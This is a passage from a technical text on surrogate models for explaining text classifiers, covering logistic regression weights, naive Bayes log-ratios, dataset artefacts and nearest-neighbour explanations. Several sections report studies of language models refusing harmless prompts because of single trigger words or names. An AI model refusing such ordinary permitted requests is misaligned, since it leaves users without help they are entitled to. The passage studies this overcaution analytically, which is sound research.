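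The improvement over the baseline is too large to be due to chance, so the weights contain some information about ChatGPT. But the model leaves most of the variation in refusals unexplained, and a ranked list of words looks equally authoritative whether the model's kappa is 0.3 or 0.9.

Confounding also affects the weights. ChatGPT refused 7% of sincere questions and 47% of insincere ones (log-odds of about −2.6 and −0.1), so any word more common in insincere questions tends to get a positive weight, even if deleting it would never change ChatGPT's response. Reuter and Schulze note that they could not tell whether ChatGPT tended to refuse questions about controversial figures or whether such people attract questions that it would refuse anyway.

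Their other data show that the wording sometimes matters. They put the names of political figures into fixed sentences such as "Write me a poem about FIGURE" and found that changing only the name could turn compliance into refusal. They also report that ChatGPT refused to tell a joke about women but told one about men. This single pair of prompts is weak evidence against a naive reading of the list, in which "men" is among the strongest predictors of refusal.

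### The same design on newer models

Later studies have mostly kept the regression and changed its inputs. In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), for example, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues trained classifiers to sort refusals into 16 categories. They chose not to predict a particular model's refusals, citing Reuter and Schulze as having covered that.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) fits a regularised logistic regression to the refusals of several language models. The features are the persona named in the prompt, the task, the phrasing and the model. The choice of model mattered most, and the phrasing relatively little. Each coefficient is relative to a reference category, which for the models was Llama2-13b. Two Qwen2.5 models each had a coefficient of −19.34, which would divide the odds of refusal by about 250 million. Such an extreme, identical value suggests that both models hardly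 ever refused. If so, the data show only that the coefficients are strongly negative, and the regularisation penalty determines their exact size.

*Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) fits a regression to a language model's predictions, using patient variables such as blood pressure and body mass index instead of words. It interprets the coefficients as what the language model has encoded about disease. These variables are easier to test than words because a researcher can change one in a patient description without changing the rest of the text.

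For refusals, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) avoids hard labels by using a continuous target, the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B responds to a prompt with "I can't". This is an imperfect measure of refusal, since a prompt the model refused had a higher value than one it answered only about 76% of the time.

The same study labelled full responses to 11,000 prompts. The model complied with 68.0% of them, so the majority baseline is almost the same as for ChatGPT in 2023. The model refused 62.7% of harmful prompts and 1.2% of harmless ones, which implies that about half the prompts were harmful. A second baseline, which predicts refusal for every harmful prompt and compliance for every harmless one, would therefore be right about 81% of the time without using any information specific to Llama. A surrogate with 80% accuracy would beat the majority baseline by 12 percentage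 points, but it might have learned only to recognise harmful requests. In Reuter and Schulze's data, the corresponding rule is no more accurate than the majority baseline, because ChatGPT complied with most questions of both kinds.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, directly tested the effect of single words. They took harmless prompts that language models had refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing a word that should not matter changed them by at most 2 points. Single words can therefore cause refusals, much more often in some models than in others. The study chose the words from a model's internal activity, so it does not show that a surrogate's top weights would identify the same ones.

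*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a possible mechanism. Harmful examples used in safety training also contain harmless wording, and a model can learn to refuse in response to that wording. If so, both of Reuter and Schulze's explanations could be true of the same name. A politician who attracts offensive questions appears in many refused training examples, so the model may learn to refuse innocent questions about that person too.

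Word lists can also miss model behaviour that depends on the form of a request. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) first tested topics by inserting them into a fixed question, "What do you think of [topic]?". This method found refusals on openly sensitive subjects such as fraud, but missed others, such as refusals of incomplete requests or of questions about the model's personal preferences.

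### Why a large weight need not mean an important word

A weight is the change in score per unit of a feature, so it depends on the unit. If "film" and "tedious" both have a weight of 0.5 with the TF-IDF multipliers from the earlier example (0.11 and 3.9), one more "film" changes the score by 0.055 and one more "tedious" by 1.95. These would be the weights if the same classifier were expressed in plain counts, a ratio of 35 to 1 instead of equal weights. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its feature removes the unit. It also accounts for frequency, which matters because a word that occurs in three reviews cannot explain many decisions, whatever its weight.

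Changing a feature's unit and refitting also changes the classifier, because the penalty depends on the size of the weights. A rare word has large TF-IDF values, so it needs only a small weight to have a given effect, and the penalty limits that effect less than it would with plain counts.

The weights also depend on the strength of the penalty. When there are more words than texts, some set of weights usually reproduces every training label. Without a penalty, logistic regression could then keep reducing its loss by making the weights larger, so the penalty largely determines their final size. ELI5 tuned the penalty separately for four versions of its newsgroup classifier, which used either counts or TF-IDF values, with or without common words. Their accuracies ranged from 85.2% to 89.3%, but the total contribution of the words in the kidney-stone message ranged from 1.747 to 6.788.

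The form of the penalty determines how words that occur together share their weight. Suppose "special" and "effects" always appear together, and the pair should add 1.2 to the score. A penalty on squared weights favours 0.6 for each, since 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, while giving one word all the weight yields 1.2² = 1.44. A penalty on absolute weights is 1.2 however the total is split, so one word may get all of it and the other none. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) describes the same effect in brain imaging, where an informative measurement can get a weight of zero because others suffice. Naive Bayes instead counts both "special" and "effects" in full.

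One partial remedy is to add up the weights of words that usually occur together and report the total for the group. Another is to refit the surrogate on different samples of texts, which shows when the larger weight keeps switching between two words.

### Large weights on irrelevant features

A feature unrelated to the class can get a large weight because it cancels noise in another feature. Refitting may not expose this problem, since the weight can also be stable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, analysed this effect in classifiers of brain recordings, and their argument applies to any linear model.

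Review length could lead a linear classifier to give a substantial weight to a word that is unrelated to opinion. Suppose favourable reviews use "great" more often, long reviews use every word more often, and length has nothing to do with opinion. A high count of "great" might then mean that a review is favourable or only that it is long. The count of "the" measures length, so subtracting some multiple of it from the count of "great" gives a better indication of opinion. The classifier therefore gives "the" a substantial negative weight, although "the" is equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews.

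In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the irrelevant feature even gets the larger weight. The first feature averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, and the second averages 0 in both. Within each class, the variances and the covariance of the two features are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30\\ -0.30 & 0.15\end{pmatrix}$$

The best linear weights are proportional to the inverse of this matrix times the difference between the class averages:

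$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}0.15 & 0.30\\ 0.30 & 1.02\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.45\\0.90\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

The second feature has twice the weight of the first, although it carries no information about the class by itself. But using both features raises the correlation between score and class from 0.83 to 0.92, so the weight is not a mistake.

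To recover which features actually vary with the score, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights *w* into a *pattern* *a*:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}$$

Here Σ<sub>x</sub> is the covariance matrix over both classes together. The difference between the class averages adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of the first feature, which becomes 3.27. With *w* = (1, 2),

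$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix}3.27 & -0.30\\ -0.30 & 0.15\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.67\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The variance of the score is 1 × 2.67 + 2 × 0 = 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0). It correctly shows that only the first feature differs between the classes.

In simulations with 64 features, Haufe and colleagues compared weights and patterns with the true signal. Weights fitted without a penalty had a correlation of 0.44 with the signal, and weights fitted with a penalty had correlations between 0.65 and 0.76. The converted patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. All the classifiers gave large weights to one area with no signal, and these weights were so stable across repetitions that they would have passed a significance test. A penalty that sets most weights to zero does not solve the problem, because some of the remaining weights can still serve to cancel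 noise.

For a surrogate, though, the pattern measures something different from the weight. By the second formula, the pattern is the rescaled covariance of each word with the surrogate's score. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the weights affect the pattern only through the predictions. If the surrogate closely matches the network's log-odds, its pattern is therefore close to the rescaled covariance of each word with those log-odds, which can be computed without a surrogate. For a least-squares surrogate without a penalty, the pattern is proportional to that covariance on the texts used to fit the surrogate.

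A pattern thus shows which words accompany the network's positive labels, including words that the network ignores. "Newsletter" would have a large pattern value if it were common in favourable reviews, whatever the network did with it. If the network corrects for length by using the count of "the", the negative weight would show this, but a pattern value of zero would not. Haufe and colleagues wanted to locate signals in the brain, for which the pattern is the right quantity. Someone explaining a network wants to know what it would do if a word were removed. The weight shows what the surrogate would do, which may differ from what the network would do.

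Printing the weight and the pattern side by side is therefore useful. Where they agree, the word both accompanies the label and moves the surrogate's score. A large weight with a pattern value near zero suggests noise cancelling, and the reverse suggests a word that merely occurs alongside others. Ablation on the target model is the way to check either explanation. Haufe and colleagues note that weak accuracy may be a reason not to interpret a pattern at all, which is relevant to a refusal model only five points above its baseline.

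### Why counting words can match a deep network

A weighted word count can imitate a network with many millions of parameters partly because many classification tasks barely require word order. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words of sentences that BERT and two related models had classified correctly. On five of six two-label tasks, 75% to 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same. The figure for film-review sentences was 84.04%. On the sixth task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 50.69%, which is about chance, so these models can evidently use word order when a task depends on it.

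A bag-of-words surrogate gives a sentence and its shuffled copy the same score, so these results suggest that the network often behaves like a bag-of-words model. The surrogate's fidelity could still exceed 84%, because fidelity is measured on sentences in their natural order, and a surrogate can match the network on those even if shuffling would change the network's label.

Pham and colleagues also examined film-review sentences that a network still classified correctly after five different shuffles. They used LIME to find the most important word in each sentence and looked it up in a dictionary of positive and negative words, which contained about 57% of these words. When the word was listed as positive, the sentence was always positive, and when it was listed as negative, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time. Overall, they estimate that one word is enough to predict the label of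 at least 60% of the sentences, though guessing would get half of them right.

Another of their experiments shows why a surrogate's agreement with a network on ordinary text may not reveal how sensitive the network is to word order. They trained a network to detect sentences in which two words had been swapped, and then trained it on film reviews. Its accuracy on shuffled reviews was 76.97%, compared with 84.26% for a network without the extra training. On ordinary reviews, both were about 94% accurate. The network with the extra training was clearly more sensitive to word order, but a word-weight surrogate might match both networks about equally well on ordinary reviews, because real reviews seldom come in pairs that differ only in word order (negation is the obvious exception).

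The other part of the explanation concerns how networks learn. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, followed networks during training and compared them with linear classifiers. They measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for:

$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y\mid L)$$

Here *F* is the network's label, *L* the linear classifier's label and *Y* the true label. *I(F;Y)* is the information the network's label gives about the true label, and *I(F;Y | L)* is the information it adds once the linear classifier's label is known. Early in training, μ was close to *I(F;Y)*, so the linear classifier accounted for nearly everything the network had learned. Later the network learned more complex features, but μ stayed roughly level, which means the network kept what it had learned first.

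Nakkiran and colleagues included a control much like the one recommended earlier for surrogates. On one image task, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's performance at the end of the early phase. A classifier that was equally accurate but made its errors at random accounted for 31%. Much of the agreement was therefore specific to linear classifiers, although any accurate classifier would have shown some. They also warn that, despite this agreement, the network's decision boundary may be nonlinear and very complex. Similarly, a linear surrogate can have high fidelity even if the network does not compute a weighted sum of words.

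Their experiments used images and synthetic data. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found a similar order of learning in text. They made copies of a dataset that preserved only interactions among up to a given number of words, and tested a network on them at each stage of training. The network's error on simple interactions levelled off while it kept learning more complex ones. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how models change during training, cites related evidence from language models. Very early in training, the models' predictions correlate with how common each word is, and the models soon develop a component that predicts the next word from the current one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), language models early in training approximate the frequencies of short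 word sequences well.

The cause is not settled. *Position* suggests that networks may simply favour patterns that occur often in their training data, and that these patterns happen to be simple. If so, a network could learn a common three-word phrase before a rare single word, and a surrogate's list of single words would miss some of what the network learned first.

These training results concern networks that learn a task from examples or learn to predict words. A large language model that labels reviews from a written instruction may have had no training on that task, so the results are weak evidence of how closely a word-count model could imitate it. The shuffling test still works for the language model. An auditor can send it each review twice, once with the words in random order, and count how many labels change.

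## What Naive Bayes shows about the words in each predicted class

Once the target model has labelled a collection of reviews, fitting a naive Bayes surrogate takes little more than counting the words in each of the two predicted classes. Each word then gets a score that, unlike a logistic regression weight, doesn't depend on which other words are in the vocabulary. This makes the scores easy to interpret, but it also makes the surrogate a poorer imitation of the target model.

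### From Bayes' rule to one number per word

Write + and − for the two predicted labels and *x* for a review. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the network labels the review positive:

$$\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = \frac{P(+)}{P(-)}\times\frac{P(x\mid +)}{P(x\mid -)}$$

Nobody can estimate the probability of a whole review from counts, because almost every review is unique. Naive Bayes gets around this with its independence assumption, which makes the probability of a review a product of word probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

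$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)} + \sum_w n_w r_w, \qquad r_w = \log\frac{P(w\mid +)}{P(w\mid -)}$$

In this word-count form, *n<sub>w</sub>* is the number of times word *w* occurs in the review, *P(w | +)* is the share of words in the positive pile that are *w*, and *r<sub>w</sub>* is the word's *log-ratio*.

The word-presence form records only whether a review contains each word, so ten uses of "superb" count the same as one. *P(w | +)* is the share of positive reviews that contain *w*. Missing words also count as evidence, and each one adds the logarithm of (1 − *P(w | +)*) / (1 − *P(w | −)*).

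A word that never occurs in the negative pile would have an infinite log-ratio. To prevent this, one adds a small number α to every count, which is called *smoothing*. In the word-count form,

$$r_w = \log\frac{y_w^{+}+\alpha}{n^{+}+\alpha V} - \log\frac{y_w^{-}+\alpha}{n^{-}+\alpha V}$$

where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the number of times the word occurs in a pile, *n* is the total number of words in that pile, and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. In the word-presence form, *y<sub>w</sub>* and *n* count reviews instead of words, and 2α replaces α*V*. If "tedious" occurs 10 times in the positive pile and 40 times in an equally large negative pile, then with α = 1 its log-ratio is log(11/41), or −1.3. Each "tedious" in a review lowers the surrogate's log-odds by that amount.

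### Log-probabilities in a medical-device classifier

To tell which of two classes a word favours, you need its probability in both. Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, compared methods for sorting 42,000 Chinese descriptions of medical devices into three official risk classes. For naive Bayes, they list the ten words with the highest log-probability in each class. "Needle" has a log-probability of −6.07 in Class III, the riskiest, so it makes up about 0.23% of the total TF-IDF weight of words in that class.

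Five of the ten words listed for Class III are also listed for Class II: "product", "needle", "consists", "used" and "tube". They rank high because device descriptions in both classes use them often. Subtracting the Class II value from the Class III value gives a log-ratio of 0.22 for "needle", so it is only about 25% more common in Class III. The log-ratio for "tube" is −0.42, so it is about a third less common in Class III.

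This naive Bayes model learned from the official risk classes, so it was a classifier in its own right and not a surrogate. It based its decisions on its probabilities. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives an example of a naive Bayes classifier and a decision graph that makes the same decision on every possible input, so exact explanations of such a classifier are possible. But they would not explain the convolutional neural network from the same study as this model, which classified 88% of devices correctly. To explain the network, one would replace the official classes with the network's predictions and count the words again.

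The study also reports 52% accuracy for a different version of naive Bayes, whose inputs were numbers computed by BERT. This figure does not measure how well the version with readable words performs.

### Counting "special effects" twice

Suppose a network labels 500 reviews positive and 500 negative. "Special" and "effects" always occur together, in 120 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. The network therefore gives a positive label to 75% of the reviews that contain both words, which is odds of 3 to 1.

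In the word-presence form, "special" has a probability of 120/500 = 0.24 in the positive pile and 40/500 = 0.08 in the negative pile, a ratio of 3. "Effects" has the same ratio. Leaving other words aside, naive Bayes multiplies the two as if they were independent evidence:

$$\frac{500}{500}\times\frac{0.24}{0.08}\times\frac{0.24}{0.08} = 9$$

The surrogate's odds are 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of a positive label, instead of 75%. It also counts the absence of the phrase twice, so it gives reviews without the phrase a 41% chance of a positive label, while the network labels 45% of them positive.

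Logistic regression avoids this mistake because it fits all the weights together. To match the network on reviews with and without the phrase, the two words' weights must add up to 1.29, and a light penalty on squared weights splits this into about 0.645 each. Naive Bayes, written in the same form, gives each word the full 1.29.

Double counting can also change the predicted label. Suppose a review with the phrase also contains "tedious", which is five times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones and independent of the phrase. The correct odds of a positive label are 3 to 5, but naive Bayes computes 9 to 5 and predicts positive. Longer phrases make the error worse. If the five words of "based on a true story" always occurred together, each with a ratio of 3, the surrogate's odds would be 243 to 1. Naive Bayes can therefore agree with many of the network's labels even when its log-odds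 are far too extreme, so double counting lowers *R*² more than label agreement.

Terner, Petersen and Wang (2025) point out in *Discriminative classification with generative features* that naive Bayes is a logistic regression on log-ratios with every coefficient fixed at one. As a compromise, they fit those coefficients to the data. In the example, any two coefficients that sum to one would give the correct odds. Their method often outperformed both naive Bayes and ordinary logistic regression in simulations and on seven real datasets. But a fitted coefficient depends on the other words and can be negative, so it is no easier to interpret than an ordinary logistic regression weight.

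*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) is the classic comparison of naive Bayes and logistic regression. Naive Bayes is *generative* because it models how the words arise in each class. Logistic regression is *discriminative* because it models only the label given the words. Ng and Jordan showed that with unlimited data, logistic regression makes at most as many errors as naive Bayes. However, naive Bayes can approach its own final error rate with far fewer examples, because the number it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features rather than in proportion to it. They therefore expected naive Bayes to do better on small samples and logistic regression on large ones.

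Xue and Titterington's *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”* questions how reliable this pattern is. The proof also fits text poorly, because it assumes that every feature's probability stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, and rare words come very close to 0. For surrogates, how quickly naive Bayes learns from examples matters mainly when queries to the target model are expensive. An auditor who can obtain 50,000 predicted labels will usually get higher fidelity from logistic regression.

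### Why a large log-ratio does not show that the network used the word

Naive Bayes gets the combined odds wrong, but its separate numbers for "special" and "effects" are correct descriptions. Each word occurs in three times as many reviews that the network labels positive as reviews that it labels negative. The log-ratios could be the same whether the network responds to one of these words, to both, or only to "thrilling", which occurs in the same reviews.

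A log-ratio is thus closer to the patterns of Haufe and colleagues than to a regression weight. In the earlier example, logistic regression gave "the" a large negative weight to correct for long reviews. The log-ratio of "the" would be close to zero, because it makes up about the same share of the words in favourable and unfavourable reviews.

Naive Bayes also reverses the order in which a text classifier works, because it models the words given the label. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) objects to using classifiers to study how Democrats and Republicans speak in the US Senate, because a classifier treats party as a function of word choice when word choice is more plausibly a function of party. A deep text model, however, does compute the label from the words, so Naive Bayes summarizes the network's decisions but doesn't describe how the network makes them.

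The generative direction does fit a language model that writes text for a given label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained naive Bayes classifiers on the individual words in sentences that language models had written for given labels. The classifiers did much better on sentences written by other language models than on sentences written by people, which suggests that the models share some patterns in their writing.

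### Comparing predicted labels with true labels

A second set of log-ratios, computed from the true labels of the same reviews, serves as the control described earlier. For each word, one can then take the difference

$$d_w = r_w^{\text{predicted}} - r_w^{\text{true}}$$

The network strengthens a word's link to a class if *d<sub>w</sub>* has the same sign as the true-label log-ratio. If the signs differ, the network weakens the link, or reverses it if the difference is large enough.

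Suppose "predictable" occurs in 100 of 1,000 reviews, and that people and the network each label 500 of the 1,000 positive and 500 negative. Of the 100 reviews containing the word, people label 35 positive and 65 negative, while the network labels 20 positive and 80 negative. In the word-presence form without smoothing, the log-ratio is −0.62 under true labels and −1.39 under predicted labels, so the network has strengthened the link between "predictable" and negative reviews.

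Both calculations use the same texts, so the difference comes entirely from reviews the network got wrong. If it mislabelled 20 positive reviews with the word as negative and 5 negative ones as positive, a simple test of whether the errors lean one way is

$$z = \frac{20-5}{\sqrt{20+5}} = 3$$

This would be convincing for a word chosen in advance. But a word picked from the whole vocabulary may show a difference by chance, as noted earlier, and it still needs to be tested by ablation.

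Strengthened links are usually more informative than weakened ones, because random errors do not strengthen links on average. A network that flipped one label in ten at random would weaken almost every link. For instance, if 75% of the reviews containing a word were positive, the flips would reduce that to 70%, and the word's log-ratio would fall from 1.10 to 0.85. The link for "predictable" might strengthen because the network treats the word as criticism even in "never predictable", or because it gives too much weight to "formulaic", which often occurs in the same reviews.

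### Rare words and the prior of Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn

Sorting a vocabulary by log-ratio usually puts rare words at the top. A word used four times could easily appear only in positive reviews by chance, which is much less likely for a word used 400 times. Monroe and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. The odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, but the odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high. Adding 0.5 to the counts made the ratios finite but still left rare words, such as the stem of "bankruptcy", at the top. Ranking by the plain difference in frequency instead favoured common words like "the" and "to".

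Their solution has two parts. The first is to divide each log-ratio by its standard error. They use odds instead of probabilities in the ratio, which makes little difference for most words:

$$\delta_w = \log\frac{y_w^{+}+\alpha_w}{n^{+}+\alpha_0-y_w^{+}-\alpha_w} - \log\frac{y_w^{-}+\alpha_w}{n^{-}+\alpha_0-y_w^{-}-\alpha_w}$$

$$z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sigma_w}, \qquad \sigma_w^2 \approx \frac{1}{y_w^{+}+\alpha_w}+\frac{1}{y_w^{-}+\alpha_w}$$

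The second part is the choice of α<sub>w</sub>. Ordinary smoothing adds the same amount to every word's count. Monroe and colleagues instead add an amount proportional to how common the word is in a larger body of text, in their case Senate speeches on many topics. This is like adding α<sub>0</sub> words of typical text to each side before counting. Because both sides get the same text, the prior pulls every word towards equal use, and only a word with enough evidence keeps a high score.

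Suppose each pile of film reviews contains 100,000 words and the prior adds 500,000 words of typical review text to each pile. The table compares three invented words under ordinary smoothing, which adds 0.5 to each count, and under this prior.

| Word | Uses in positive and negative reviews | Log-ratio, ordinary smoothing | *z*, ordinary smoothing | *z*, informative prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
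| "wuxia" | 4 and 0 | 2.20 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| "wonderful" | 240 and 80 | 1.10 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| "the" | 5,200 and 4,900 | 0.06 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

The log-ratio alone ranks "wuxia" first. Dividing it by its standard error puts "wonderful" first but leaves "the" above the usual cutoff of 1.96, and adding the prior brings "the" below it. The informative prior had a similar effect on the Senate speeches, where stems such as "infant" and "brutal" replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" in the top 20 Republican words.

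The size of the prior is a matter of judgement, and a large enough prior can hide real differences. Monroe and colleagues chose a prior equivalent to 500 words per party per day, roughly the average amount of speech on a topic. They also tried a different prior that sets most differences to exactly zero. With that prior, only a handful of words differed between the parties, and only very slightly, in speeches congratulating sports teams, where they expected no partisan language. A similar check on a surrogate would be to shuffle the network's labels among the reviews and count how many words still stand out.

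The standard error treats each use of a word as separate evidence, but uses in the same review are often related. For example, one long review may mention a character's name 15 times. Counting the reviews that contain a word, rather than its total uses, avoids this problem.

### Artefact words in language-inference data

Researchers have found some well-known dataset artefacts by counting words. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

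Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI test examples, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label, even though the task should be close to impossible without the premise. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it correctly labelled 52% to 54%.

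To find the responsible words, they computed the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) between each word and label:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)P(c)} = \log\frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w)}$$

With two labels, a word's log-ratio is the difference between its two PMI values. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count, so rare words could not rank high. "Nobody", "no" and "sleeping" were among the words that indicated contradiction, and "outdoors" and "animal" indicated entailment. Workers seem to have used shortcuts, such as replacing "dog" with "animal" to produce a safe entailment, or describing someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" indicated contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

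These word lists come from true labels, so they show that the data contains shortcuts but not that any network uses them. To test networks, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("Easy") and wrong ("Hard"). The best of three neural networks scored 93.4% on the Easy examples and 72.7% on the Hard ones. They concluded that such networks rely heavily on artefacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but the Hard set could also contain ambiguous or mislabelled examples, which would lower any model's score. Since 72.7% is far above chance, the network must also have learned much about how the two sentences relate.

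*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) comes closer to a surrogate. It trained a logistic regression to predict, from the words of a hypothesis, whether a neural network that saw only hypotheses would be more than 70% confident in its answer. The logistic regression was right more than 78% of the time on new examples, though how good that is depends on how often the network was confident. "Not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were the top words for contradiction, with an average network confidence of 0.84. These words describe a network's behaviour, but that network was built to capture artefacts and did not read the premise.

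Better data collection can weaken such artefacts. For an Indonesian dataset, *IndoNLI* (2021) compared hypotheses written by lay people and by experts. The three words most associated with contradiction were all negations in the lay data, while the expert data had only one negation among its top three.

### Is every word that correlates with a label suspect?

"Cat" is plainly a bad reason to infer a contradiction, but it is harder to say why "amazing" is a bad reason to call a review positive. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill et al., 2021) argues that in language-understanding tasks, all correlations between single words and labels are spurious. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and so doesn't judge by that word alone. In the paper's ideal dataset, every label would be equally likely given any single word, so every log-ratio would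 be zero.

They model bias in data collection as selective rejection. Suppose a person starts from unbiased examples and rejects a fraction *r* of the negative ones that contain "amazing", drawing a new example each time. The share of positive labels among examples with the word then becomes

$$P(+\mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

Rejecting half of them raises the share from 50% to 67%. Collecting more data in the same way makes this deviation easier to detect but does not reduce it. In SNLI, a strict significance test found many more suspect words than PMI did, including common ones such as "for" and "to" that are only slightly more frequent under one label.

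Gardner and colleagues then tested whether networks respond to these words by feeding single words to a network trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared 50 words with a strong statistical link to it and 50 with a weak one. The strongly linked words raised the network's probability for the label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. A network trained on a much smaller dataset showed a difference of only 2.2 points for entailment. The test is easy to repeat with the top words of a naive Bayes surrogate, and it gives direct evidence about the network. But as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, a network may treat a word differently within a sentence.

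Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that correlation and causal effect are separate questions. If reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza, "pizza" and "delicious" both correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with another food leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" is more worrying because it could easily disappear among reviewers with different tastes. Eisenstein concludes that distinguishing the two cases requires knowledge of the subject, since word counts alone cannot do it.

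Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that removing the correlations is possible or even desirable. Balancing single words still leaves correlations between word pairs and labels, and balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn. They also argue that readers need default assumptions when the context is incomplete, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift. To show that defaults can also mislead, Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a network trained on film reviews a sentence saying that, to the writer's "great surprise", the film was not what the writer had expected. A reader cannot tell whether the surprise was pleasant, but the network labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. Three attribution methods each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words.

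Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for explaining a network. Calling every correlated word spurious would put "amazing" and "newsletter" in the same category, when the goal is usually to tell them apart. Naive Bayes can list candidate words, but a person has to judge which would be bad reasons for a prediction, and ablation is needed to find out which ones the network uses.

The list can also omit words that matter. In a four-review dataset from Schwartz and Stanovsky, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once in a positive review and once in a negative one. If a network labels all four reviews correctly, every log-ratio is zero and naive Bayes gives each review a 50% chance of being positive, even though replacing "very" with "not" or "good" with "bad", or vice versa, would reverse the network's label.

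## Nearest neighbours and kernel machines as explanations by example

An explanation can show similar texts instead of listing words. For example, if a network labels a review negative, a person can look at similar reviews that the network also labelled negative. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and kernel machines are suited to this kind of explanation because both compute a label from stored texts. How useful the explanation is depends mostly on how similarity is defined.

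### Neighbours that share words

The simplest version is a *k*-nearest-neighbours vote among a few thousand reviews, stored as TF-IDF values with the network's predicted labels. A common measure of similarity is *cosine similarity*:

$$\mathrm{sim}(x,x') = \frac{\sum_j x_j x'_j}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert}$$

Here ‖*x*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared TF-IDF values. Each shared word adds one term to the sum in the numerator, so a person can see which words make two reviews similar.

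Those words may have little to do with the network's decision. With the multipliers from the earlier example, if two reviews each use "film" five times and "tedious" once, "film" adds 0.3 to the sum and "tedious" adds 15. A character's name that occurs in 4 of 2,000 reviews has a multiplier of 6.2, so it adds about 154 if both reviews use it twice. The nearest neighbours of a review will therefore often be other reviews of the same film, whatever their writers thought of it. A network that has learned to judge opinions may ignore the name.

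Word order makes no difference either, so the earlier pair "Not bad, in fact very good" and "Not good, in fact very bad" has a cosine similarity of 1, the highest possible.

Measuring fidelity on texts the surrogate has not stored is especially important for a nearest-neighbour surrogate. With *k* = 1, every stored review is its own nearest neighbour and gets its own label back, so agreement on the stored texts is always 100%.

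The stored texts can come from outside the network's training data. An auditor of a commercial language model usually can't get that data and would use a separate collection. The neighbours are then comparable cases rather than causes of the decision. Neighbours with the opposite label may be the most useful. If two reviews differ in only a few words and the model labels them differently, the auditor can swap those words one at a time and query the model after each swap.

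### Neighbours that the network processes alike

With access to the network's internals, one can compare texts using the list of numbers, or *vector*, that each layer produces for a text. One runs all the stored texts through the network, saves the vectors from a chosen layer, and looks for neighbours among them. "A wonderful cast, wasted" and "Great actors, dreadful script" may be close together although they share no words.

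This kind of similarity comes from the network's own representation of the texts, but people can't interpret it directly. The vector's coordinates have no names, so there is no list of shared words to explain why two texts are close.

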